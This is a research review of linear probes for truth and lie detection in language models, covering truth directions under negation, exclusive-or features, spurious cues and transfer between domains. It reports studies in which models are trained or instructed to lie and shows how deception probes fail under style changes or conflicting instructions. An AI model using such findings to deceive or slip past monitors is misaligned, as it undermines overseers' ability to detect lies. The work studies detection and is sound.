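The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does so only for affirmative statements, and with negated ones it points the opposite way. Its coefficient, τp, is +1 whenever the statement would be true without "not", so it is the same for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Truth therefore moves the activations along t_G + t_P in affirmative statements and along t_G − t_P in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns t_G + t_P, which is the wrong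 direction for negated statements.

On topics outside the training data, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. The AUROC of t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA2 models.

The equation by itself is weak evidence for a general truth direction. Suppose that truth lies along some direction u in affirmative statements and v in negated ones. Setting t_G = (u + v)/2 and t_P = (u − v)/2 fits both exactly, even if u and v have nothing to do with each other. The stronger evidence comes from statements that played no part in the fit:

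- The direction t_G also separated true from false in statements joined by "and" or "or". On German translations, a classifier using t_G was only a few percentage points less accurate than on the English originals.
- Principal component analysis of the truth-related variation found two main directions, which nearly matched t_G and t_P. Adding the compound and German statements didn't produce a third of similar size.
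- Comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") separated along t_G but not along t_P. The classifier was 98% and 99% accurate on them.
- In role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent who may or may not need to hide a termite problem, the classifier told the model's clear lies from its clear truthful replies with 94% accuracy. Logistic regression managed 79%.

The role-playing result could partly reflect the incentive to lie, since the model usually lied when it had one. Bürger and colleagues checked the cases where the model stayed honest despite the incentive and found an accuracy of 82%, but there were only six.

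They also projected t_G and t_P out of the activations and trained again. True and false city statements remained separable, but a direction learned from affirmative and negated city statements no longer worked on other topics. LLaMA3-8B therefore seems to have some features that correlate with truth only within a topic, alongside the more general one. Including an equal number of statements from each topic in the training data helps keep such features out of t_G.

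### Exclusive-or features without an obvious use

The coefficient of t_P depends on the exclusive-or of truth and polarity. The exclusive-or of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. If each feature is coded as +1 for true and −1 for false, their product is −1 in exactly those cases, so reversing the sign of a direction for the product gives a direction for the exclusive-or.

In 2024, Sam Marks and Rohin Shah discussed whether language models commonly encode the exclusive-or of two features. The question arose from work by Farquhar, Shah and colleagues, who planted words such as "Banana" in texts. The normalization in CCS removes the direction for a text's ending, "Yes" or "No", but a probe can still detect "Banana" if the activations have a direction for the exclusive-or of the ending and the planted word. Shah suggested that they do have this direction, and that such directions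 might be common in neural networks. Marks thought this very unlikely and ran experiments to refute it.

He took the city statements and their negations, put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest, and recorded LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the final full stop. He then trained linear probes for three features (the name, the presence of "not", and truth) and for their exclusive-ors. All the exclusive-or probes had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. This included the probe for the exclusive-or of the name and "not", although it is unclear why a model would need to represent whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appears in a statement. He got similar results with random text that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

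The baseline accuracy for these probes is 75%, because a linear probe with no direction for the exclusive-or can still detect whether at least one of the two features is present, which gives the right answer for three of the four combinations. Another researcher used a different model and combined the names with the sentiment of product reviews. Those probes reached over 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on their exclusive-or, so the pattern may not hold for every pair of features.

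Marks and Shah, along with others who joined the discussion, considered several explanations.

The first is that the products are useful. Any yes-or-no function of a and b is a weighted sum of 1, a, b and ab. For example, (1 + a + b + ab)/4 equals 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. If a model computes many products in its early layers, later layers can therefore compute whichever of these functions are useful with a weighted sum, even if most of the products go unused.

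Products might instead arise by accident, because each layer applies nonlinear functions to mixtures of features. Marks tested this by shuffling LLaMA-2-13B's weights, which preserves many of their statistics but destroys what the model has learned. Probes on the shuffled model could still detect the name and "not", but their accuracy on the exclusive-or of the two did not exceed the 75% baseline. This suggests that the architecture alone does not produce the products, though they could still be a side effect of useful computation. Marks leaned towards an explanation of that kind, in which a probe adds up faint signals from many useful features that each correlate slightly with the combination.

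Interference could also be responsible. If the model computes feature a slightly differently when feature b is present, truth might move activations along one direction with "not" and a slightly different one without it. The difference between those directions is a direction for the product of a and b. On this account, the model never computes the exclusive-or as a separate feature.

### The algebra of an interaction

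To see how a product of two features affects a probe, suppose the concept a and another feature b are each +1 or −1. The activations are (a, b, k·ab), where k is the strength of the interaction.

Suppose that b = +1 throughout the training data. Positive examples are at (1, 1, k) and negative ones at (−1, 1, −k), so the difference of means points along (1, 0, k). On training examples the probe's score is a + k²a = (1 + k²)a, which always has the right sign. When b = −1, the activation is (a, −1, −ka), and the score is

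(1, 0, k) · (a, −1, −ka) = a − k²a = (1 − k²)a.

| Strength k | Score where b = +1 | Score where b = −1 | AUROC where b = −1 | Angle between the two conditions' directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | a | 1 | 0° |
| 0.5 | 1.25a | 0.75a | 1 | 53° |
| 1 | 2a | 0 | 0.5 | 90° |
| 2 | 5a | −3a | 0 | 127° |

b is constant in the training data, so it can't be a cue for a. The failure comes from the product ab, which equals a whenever b = +1. Shah saw this as an ordinary spurious correlation between a and ab. Marks agreed one could describe it that way but thought it much harder to prevent. A researcher can list the features that might correlate with truth and balance the data for each. Balancing for combinations is harder, because N features have 2^N − N − 1 products of two or more.

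Marks's data suggest that products are usually weaker than the features themselves. The presence of "not" was visible along the first principal component and the name along the third, while their exclusive-or appeared only from about the sixth component onwards, which corresponds to a small k. If every product were as prominent as the features, probes would rarely transfer, but a truth probe that he trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's. Shah also expected products of three or more features to be weaker still, or absent, so the number of products that matter in practice may be much lower than the formula gives.

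Training on both values of b removes the problem if the two values are equally common within each class. The second and third coordinates then average to zero, so the difference of means is (1, 0, 0) and the score is a in both conditions. If instead b = −1 in a fraction q of each class, the probe is (1, 0, k(1 − 2q)), and its score where b = −1 is [1 − k²(1 − 2q)]a. With k = 2, this score has the right sign only if q is above 3/8.

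Adding a few negated examples may therefore help little. The 550 negated statements that Levinstein and Herrmann added made up about 3% of a training set with more than 16,000 affirmative ones. Their probes weren't differences of means, so the threshold of 3/8 doesn't apply directly. Still, poor accuracy after such a small addition is weak evidence that the model lacks a usable truth direction.

### The strength of the interaction in real models

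In Bürger and colleagues' equation, k corresponds to |t_P| / |t_G|. A probe along t_G + t_P gives negated statements a score proportional to (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|². It should therefore rank them correctly when t_G is longer and backwards when t_P is longer.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both sides of this prediction layer by layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 0.1, which makes k roughly 2. Probes trained on affirmative city statements at layers 4 to 10 classified those statements almost perfectly but had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated ones. At layer 12, t_P and t_G each accounted for about 0.33 of the variance. In later layers t_G accounted for more than t_P, and the same kind of probe did well on negations.

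Bürger and colleagues also analyzed layer 12, in the closely related LLaMA3-8B, and found that negated statements did not separate along the affirmative direction, which is what the algebra predicts for k = 1. Poulis and colleagues infer that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

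The interaction also seems to be weaker in more capable models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. They counted a transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5, which is a low threshold. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

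Bao and colleagues argue from this that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found were due to the model, not the probing method. That seems only half right, because although the model determines how strong the interaction is, the training data determine whether it affects the probe. Bürger and colleagues found a direction that worked for both affirmative and negated statements in LLaMA3-8B and the chat version of Llama-2-13B, even though probes trained only on affirmative statements are unreliable in those models.

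It is also unclear whether t_P represents an interaction. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the model might encode "close association", such as that between Paris and France. This feature would be present in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so it would have the same value as τp in nearly all of these statements. It would then be a spurious cue that is correlated with truth in affirmative statements and anticorrelated with it in negated ones, and the model would not need to compute an exclusive-or.

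The comparisons of numbers may favor the reading that t_P encodes association. They are grammatically affirmative, so if t_P encoded an interaction between truth and polarity, true and false comparisons should separate along it, but they don't. Bürger and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes treats a statement as neither affirmative nor negated. Association would also explain the result, since fifty-one has no particular association with sixty-seven.

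### What a score below chance indicates

An AUROC near 0 on the target means that the probe's direction is highly informative about the concept there, but with the sign reversed. Either an interaction with k above 1 or a cue whose correlation with the concept reverses produces this result. In world A, the toy example with activations (c, 2s), the source probe's score is c + 4s. If the cue s equals c in the source and −c in the target, the target score is −3c and the AUROC is 0.

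In world B, by contrast, the directions are unrelated: the activation is (c, 0) in the source and (0, c) in the target, so the AUROC is 0.5. Real directions are never exactly at right angles, and when there is little noise, a slight negative overlap could push one score well below 0.5. But this is unlikely to happen by chance with many different pairs of source and target.

Scores consistently far below chance are therefore evidence against the simplest form of fragmentation, in which the two directions are unrelated. Such scores don't distinguish a reversed cue from an interaction. With an interaction, one direction works for both conditions, (1, 0, 0) in the example above, and training on balanced data finds it.

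A score near chance is harder to interpret. An interaction with k = 1 gives exactly 0.5, but World B has the same geometry, because its general direction (½, ½) and its flipping direction (½, −½) have equal length. With only two conditions, an interaction with k = 1 produces the same arrangement of points as two separate encodings at right angles.

Testing a third condition can distinguish them. If the model uses another direction there, so that activations are (0, 0, c), the shared direction from the first two conditions, which is (½, ½, 0) with the third coordinate added, scores every example 0. If the shared direction reflects a general representation of the concept, it should still work. The tests on German, compound statements and role-play therefore matter more than the good fit on affirmative and negated English.

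The same reasoning casts doubt on any direction researchers call general. The direction t_G came from data in which many features, such as language, never varied, so it could be a mixture of truth and, for example, the exclusive-or of truth and being in French. Balancing for negation would not remove that component. If it were strong enough, t_G would rank French statements backwards, just as the affirmative probe does with negated ones.

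Bürger replied that he and his colleagues couldn't rule this out, since nobody can test every possible change in the data. He pointed out that t_G came from simple statements on a few topics, all ending in a full stop, and still worked on new topics, new types of statement, role-play and other final punctuation. The German results are relevant to the language example, though they don't cover French itself. He agreed that it would take many more such tests to be highly confident that t_G is an elementary feature, if models have such features at all.

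## Datasets that separate the concept from its correlates

To check whether a probe relies on a particular cue, researchers can build test items in which the cue and the concept disagree. If the suspected cue is plausibility, these items would be true statements to which the model assigns low probability and false ones to which it assigns high probability. A probe that tracks plausibility instead of truth will score the false statements higher than the true ones. The next step is to retrain the probe on data in which the cue no longer predicts the concept, and to test it on a kind of item absent from those data.

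You can't tell from the original training data whether a probe has learned the concept or its correlate, as Jayabahu (2026) showed with a simple game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to tell allies the truth and lie to rivals, until it lied to rivals every time. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are the same, so training a probe on these conversations to predict the truth is identical to training it to predict the required answer. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of a for truth has an AUROC of 1 − a for the required answer.

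Probes trained only on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival conversations, so they detected the required answer almost perfectly. Probes trained on both kinds scored 1.000, but they also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-trained probe scored 0.815. The same labels can therefore produce a probe for truth or for the required answer, depending on the model.

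A test set that reverses the cue is more informative than one where the cue is uncorrelated with the concept. A reversed cue can push the probe's score far below chance, which separate encodings rarely do. The researcher also needs a matching set in which the cue and the concept still agree, to rule out the possibility that the probe fails because the items are unfamiliar in some other way.

### Text-only baselines

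A classifier trained only on the words of the examples can show which cues are available to a probe. In *False Sense of Security*, classifiers based on counts of words and short phrases separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as probes did when the training and test examples came from the same datasets. The probes might still have used different cues, so the researchers made harmful requests harmless while keeping their phrasing, for example by changing a request about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged most of these requests, but far fewer when a paraphrase also changed the phrasing. They also flagged many harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

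A cue can also come from how researchers assemble a dataset. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined detectors of hallucinations, here meaning claims that the documents supplied to a model don't support. They used RAGTruth, a dataset of human-labeled model responses to three kinds of task: question answering, summarization, and data-to-text (writing text from structured data). ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses a model's attention and activations, had an AUROC of 0.733 or 0.746, depending on the version, on responses from LLaMA-2-7B. A rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else scored 0.712.

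The rule does so well because hallucinations are much more common in data-to-text than in the other tasks. Some detectors flagged every response in the test set, so their precision equals the share of responses with hallucinations: 82% for data-to-text, 35% for question answering and 34% for summarization. If each task supplies the same number of responses, data-to-text accounts for 0.82/(0.82 + 0.35 + 0.34) = 54% of the responses with hallucinations and 0.18/(0.18 + 0.65 + 0.66) = 12% of those without. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of the share of positives it flags and the share of negatives it doesn't flag, which here is ½(0.54 + 0.88) = 0.71.

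This rule is useless within a single task, and ReDeEP scored only 0.40 on data-to-text, 0.64 on question answering and 0.58 on summarization. Data-to-text prompts contain JSON, and a linear probe could detect those prompts perfectly, so any probe trained on the pooled data can use this cue. Logistic regression on activations scored 0.80 overall and between 0.64 and 0.69 on individual tasks, so the activations seem to carry some information about hallucinations even within a single task.

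When Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, the overall AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. They attribute these low scores to cues specific to a task or dataset. The difference between tasks explains the high pooled scores, but it can't fully explain the failed transfer. Logistic regression probes trained on a single task, where the task can't be a cue, scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on the other two. These probes scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on their own tasks, so they had learned little that could transfer.

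Researchers can avoid this confusion with a crossed dataset, which combines each value of the cue with each value of the concept. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes one for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Standard probes for it learn from benchmark questions and chat messages, which also differ in format. The crossed dataset adds conversational test items, as well as real user requests that another model rewrote in a benchmark format. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the standard probes mainly tracked format, and training on pairs that separate format from context recovered a signal for context.

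However, crossing two factors doesn't remove other cues. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) studied whether models represent two ways of framing a moral question, by referring to a rule or to consequences. Shi balanced the framing against the verdict, but the questions came from templates. Rule questions used phrases such as "Given the social rule that", while consequence questions began with "Considering the outcomes". To test whether a probe for the framing had only learned the templates, Shi wrote 32 items with new phrasing.

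| Classifier | Accuracy on template questions | Accuracy on rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Frequencies of word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 |
| Linear probe on activations | 1.000 | 0.594 |
| Keyword matching | 0.879 | 0.750 |

The word-frequency classifiers also scored perfectly on the templates, so the probe's perfect score there is no evidence that it detects anything beyond wording. Shi takes the probe's smaller drop on the rewritten questions as a sign that it uses more than word statistics. But the probe's accuracy on those questions, 0.594, is 19 out of 32, only three more than the better word-frequency classifier got right, and random guessing would get at least 19 right about 19% of the time.

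Keyword matching with a hand-picked list of words that mark each framing did better than the probe, so the rewritten questions still contained cues in their wording. Shi points out that this is hard to avoid because a question has to indicate its framing somehow. Shi also tested the probe on source datasets held out of training one at a time. It was at least 90% accurate on three of them but only 52% accurate on the fourth, where both kinds of question start with the same words.

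### Lie detectors and conflicting instructions

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) carried out both steps of the design for lie detection. They count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a character who believes the response. They include these cases because users see the same false content either way.

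The dataset contains 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who would deny the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a citizen of the Federation in *Star Trek*. In this form of the dataset, the system prompt reveals the label, because every true answer comes from the assistant and every false one from a character. The true answer was also the more likely one in 83% of the pairs.

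For a harder test, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the character's prompt. The true answer is now less likely than the false one, and it disobeys the instruction to play the character. Truth therefore runs against both likelihood and compliance. They also built three smaller test sets around individual cues:

- Likelihood: The model takes part in a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After many rounds with mostly wrong answers, the wrong answer to the next question is always the more likely one.
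- The character's belief: The prompt says that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 to be 13 but leaves her free to give any answer.
- Compliance: The prompt requires an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as (13), which breaks the rule, and the wrong one as [11], which follows it. Other items require round brackets, so the shape of the bracket is not itself a cue.

They then trained a new probe on data that included Marks and Tegmark's affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words, now placed in a chat, and similar statements about chemical elements. In a third type of example, the true answer conflicts with the instructions. For instance, the system prompt says to always answer "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data include both answers and label "Yes" as true, even though the model assigns "No" a probability above 99%.

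These conflicting examples made up a third of the data, less than the 3/8 that a difference of means would need in world A, the toy example with activations (c, 2s). But von Klinski and colleagues used logistic regression, which penalizes every misclassified example, so its weights must also work for the minority. In world A, it would learn (1, 0) even if only a third of the examples were conflicting.

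The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The rows below the new probe are earlier probes, which differ mainly in their training data.

| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Character's prompt for both | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements and conflicting instructions (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Statements as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
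| Statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with an incentive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
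| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

When both answers had the character's prompt, the new probe scored 0.976 and the earlier probes scored between 0.325 and 0.901. On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes ranked obedient wrong answers above disobedient correct ones. The remaining earlier probe ranked answers in the wrong order on two of the other test sets.

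Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether the earlier probes failed because the shared prompt precedes an answer that the model would not have given itself. They placed both answers after the assistant's prompt instead, where likelihood and compliance favor the truth. The score of the probe based on "Did you lie?" rose from 0.328 to 0.991, and most of the other probes also improved. So the direction of the cues seems to matter more than whether the model produced the text.

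The conflicting instructions account for only part of the new probe's advantage. The plain-text probe scored 0.607 when it used the last token of the statement and 0.898 when it used the token that ends the assistant's turn. Adding the chat format changed the latter score to 0.885, and adding the conflicting instructions raised it to 0.976. On the compliance test, the conflicting instructions raised the score much more, from 0.105 to 1.000.

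A probe's score on the compliance test also poorly predicts its score on the characters. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt scored 0.032 on the compliance test and 0.901 with the character's prompt, even though replying truthfully means disobeying instructions in both. Perhaps the model represents following a rule about brackets and playing a character as different kinds of compliance.

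The new probe's success with the characters is evidence against one form of fragmentation. The probe was trained on short statements and yes-or-no answers on three topics, while the characters gave free-form answers on many others. If Llama encoded truth along an unrelated direction whenever it played a character, the probe would have scored near 0.5. The probe also scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4, although the probe trained on replies to the same prompt did better on Gemma 3, with 0.934.

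### Training on varied styles and testing on unseen ones

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tests how probes respond when the style of the answers changes. Four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to give a false answer. Linear probes distinguished the two conditions with AUROCs of at least 0.998. A word-frequency classifier scored only 0.48 to 0.56, presumably because it did not receive the instructions. This text-only baseline gave no warning of what happened when the style changed.

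Kumar added a style request to both instructions, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate." The other styles were Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. Averaged over all eight styles, the AUROC fell to 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. Kumar suggests the larger models adopt a style more faithfully, which overwrites the surface differences the probes had learned.

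Kumar then trained probes for the 4B and 27B models on the original data plus pirate, formal, robotic and poetic answers. The average AUROC on the four held-out styles was 0.979 for 4B and 0.983 for 27B, compared with 0.997 and 1.000 on the styles in the training data.

Only the scores on unseen styles test for fragmentation. If a model encoded deception along a separate direction in each style, a probe could add up the four directions from its training data and rank the examples in those styles perfectly, but its AUROC would be 0.5 on a fifth style with its own direction. The average of 0.98 on unseen styles is therefore incompatible with complete fragmentation.

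The varied training explains only part of the difference between 0.485 and 0.983. In the second experiment, the ordinary probe, trained without the variety, already scored 0.916 on the unseen styles for the 4B model and 0.921 for the 27B model, so the variety added only about 0.06. Kumar had chosen a different layer for the 27B model, which could explain most of its recovery. The 4B model's ordinary probe also did much better than before, scoring 0.993 on robotic answers instead of 0.542, for example. Most of the gain from variety on unseen styles came from Shakespearean and sarcastic answers, since childlike and slang answers were already above 0.98. Still, the ordinary probe's score of about 0.92 is evidence that the styles share a direction.

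That direction may not represent deception. Models instructed to lie still included the correct answer in 29% to 41% of their responses, depending on the model. The probes separated these failed lies from honest answers as well as they separated successful lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. Kumar thinks the probes more likely detect the instruction to lie, though detecting an intention to deceive would produce the same result. Every style kept the instruction, so varying the style couldn't reveal whether the probes relied on it. When von Klinski and colleagues put true and false answers after the same prompt, the score of a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438.

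### Cues that nobody listed

A conflict test can show whether a probe relies on a suspected cue, and so can removing the cue from the activations. Kumar tested whether deception probes detect the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing everything in the activations that correlated with this uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. But researchers can only test for cues they have thought of, so a probe can pass every available test and still fail on new data.

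This happened with the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4. It scored at least 0.99 on all three smaller test sets but 0.171 when both answers followed a character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that there are more cues to find. A model in character may answer "Did you lie?" from the character's point of view. The test with Nora might not detect this, because its prompt describes her belief without requiring her to express it.

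If a probe still fails after researchers have balanced every cue on their list, the cause could be an unlisted cue or fragmentation. On Gemma 3, the new lie detector had an AUROC of 0.992 for the conspiracy theorist and 0.693 for a British wizard from the world of Harry Potter, when both answers came after the character's prompt. The lower score is compatible with both explanations. The model may have a strong feature for what is true in the books, which would be an unlisted cue because the training data never separated it from real-world truth. The model may also encode real-world truth along a partly different direction when it plays a wizard, which would be fragmentation.

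## Transfer between domains and the case for separate representations

One low score on a new kind of example, such as the lie detector's score on the wizard, is hard to interpret by itself. Researchers often train a probe on each of many domains, test every probe on all of them, and arrange the scores in a grid called a transfer table. If the rows are training domains and the columns are test domains, the diagonal shows how well each probe does on its own domain. Low scores off the diagonal are the main evidence for the claim that models have several separate representations of truth.

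The natural comparison for an off-diagonal score is the diagonal score in the same column, because some domains are hard for every probe. For example, Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." Its AUROC was about 1 on such statements but about 0.6 on similar statements that list five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored only about 0.75 on them, so most of the drop would have occurred even without a change of domain.

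The diagonal score isn't a strict upper limit, though. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, than probes trained on MMLU. The diagonal score can also be misleadingly high, because a probe trained on the target domain can use spurious cues there. A large gap between the two scores could therefore come from cues in either domain.

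### The case for several notions of truth

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. They used ten datasets and four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The probes read the activation at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the probes' AUROC was 0.85 on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, 0.92 on Winobias, a dataset of questions about whom a pronoun refers to, and 0.92 on math problems.

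Most of the transfer scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a shared representation. Orgad and colleagues recorded the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so no score could be below 0.5, and a probe that ranked answers backwards could still score well. They also found that the probes rarely transferred better than a simple measure of the model's confidence, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. (A logit is a token's raw score before conversion to a probability.) Probes did transfer among datasets that require recalling facts, and among those that require common sense. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have many "skill-specific" mechanisms for truthfulness.

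The comparison with logits shows that confidence could account for most of the transfer, but it does not prove that it does, because two scores can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes. If the probes ranked answers correctly where the logits did not, the probes would be using some other information that transfers.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) examined the probes' directions as well as their scores. It used seven datasets: general questions (NQ, SimpleQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD), biology questions (BioASQ) and math word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and the labels again marked whether the model's answer was correct. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, but the biology and math datasets were isolated from the rest.

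They then measured the cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Qwen, it was below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ. Probes transferred better between tasks with more similar directions, with a correlation of 0.59.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. These probes were about as accurate as the ordinary ones. For most pairs of tasks, fewer than 15% of the coordinates with nonzero weights overlapped, compared with over 30% for TriviaQA and NQ. They concluded that models probably have multiple irreconcilable "geometries of truth".

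This is the strongest form of the case for separate representations, because the transfer scores, the angles and the sparse weights all group the tasks in the same way. But all three measurements come from the same kind of single-task probe, so a spurious cue in the training data would affect them all.

### What a failure in both directions implies

In world A, the toy example with activations (c, 2s), the cue s equals the concept c only in domain 1. A probe trained on domain 1 has weights (1, 2) and performs at chance in domain 2, but a probe trained on domain 2 has weights (1, 0) and is always right in both domains. So when a cue matches the concept in only one domain, transfer fails from that domain to the other but works in the opposite direction.

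Now each domain has its own cue, and the activations are (c, 2s, 2r). In domain 1, s equals c and r is independent of c. In domain 2, r equals c and s is independent of c. The probes for domains 1 and 2 are (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). On the other domain, their scores are c + 4s and c + 4r, so both have an accuracy of 50%. Classifying along the direction (1, 0, 0) would still identify the concept perfectly in both domains.

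| | Cue in domain 1 only | A different cue in each domain | Separate encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the concept keep its direction? | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUROC, trained on 1 and tested on 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| AUROC, trained on 2 and tested on 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Cosine similarity of the two probes | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0 |

So failure in both directions doesn't prove fragmentation. The AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.5 in the table differ, but noise along the cue would bring the 0.75 closer to 0.5. Success in only one direction is more informative, because it is evidence against completely separate encodings and suggests that the failed probe used a cue. For example, Orgad and colleagues found unexplained asymmetric transfer between TriviaQA and math. This is consistent with a cue in one of the two datasets, although their scoring method doesn't rule out that the successful probe ranked answers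 backwards.

Low cosine similarity is ambiguous in the same way. If each probe puts weight 1 on the shared concept and weight k on its own cue, the similarity is 1/(1 + k²), which is 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.2 for k = 2. "Orthogonal" is also a loose description of values up to 0.5, since two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have an absolute similarity of about 0.02. A covariance-weighted comparison would be more informative, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. The correlation of 0.59 means that similarity accounts for about 35% of the variation in transfer. Similarity can't explain any asymmetry in transfer, because it is the same in both directions.

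The sparse probes are weaker evidence for separate representations than they seem. When two coordinates carry the same information, the sparsity penalty favors using only one, and small differences in the data can determine which. Two probes could then use different coordinates and still transfer perfectly.

Azizian and colleagues also tried to build a probe for each task from the other six. Training on all six together gave much lower scores than training on the target. They then used target labels to find the best weighted sum of the six individual probes, which also scored lower than training on the target. They inferred that the target's truth direction lies outside the space spanned by the other probes.

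The inference is right for the direction that the target's own probe uses, but a shared direction could also lie outside the span of the other domains' probes. Suppose seven domains share a concept coordinate c, and each domain i has its own cue sᵢ. Any weighted sum of six probes that keeps the concept also keeps some weight on the cues. Weighting the six equally gives a score of c + ⅔(s₁ + … + s₆), which has an AUROC of 0.81 in the seventh domain. The concept coordinate alone would have an AUROC of 1, but no weighted sum of the six probes equals it.

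When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven tasks, it did about as well as the sum of the seven individual probes. This result is weak evidence about whether the directions overlap. They took it as a sign of orthogonality, arguing that overlapping directions would interfere with each other, but adding two identical probes gives the same direction again. For a difference of means on balanced datasets of equal size, the pooled probe is exactly the average of the individual ones, whatever the angles between them.

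There is some evidence that these tasks have their own cues. Orgad and colleagues also trained probes on the activation at the end of the question, before the model had written its answer. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the probes' AUROC was 0.76 on TriviaQA, 0.82 on Winobias and 0.72 on math. These probes probably detected whether the model could answer the question. A trivia question may be hard because its subject is obscure, and a math problem because it takes many steps, so signs of difficulty could easily differ from task to task.

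### Studies that found better transfer

In 2024, one researcher trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, an older model, by combining eight fitting methods with 18 datasets and ten layers. Among the probes from the 13th layer onwards, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probes trained on the target datasets. The probe that transferred best, a difference-of-means probe trained to recognize the topics of encyclopedia articles, recovered 92.8%.

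Recovered accuracy makes weak transfer look better than it is. If the best probe on a dataset is right 80% of the time, guessing recovers 62.5% of its accuracy, and a probe that is right 64% of the time meets the 80% criterion. The best of 1,500 probes is also not typical of the rest. In the transfer table, the datasets clustered by which of three papers they came from. Each paper had its own prompt style, so format may have affected transfer as much as subject did.

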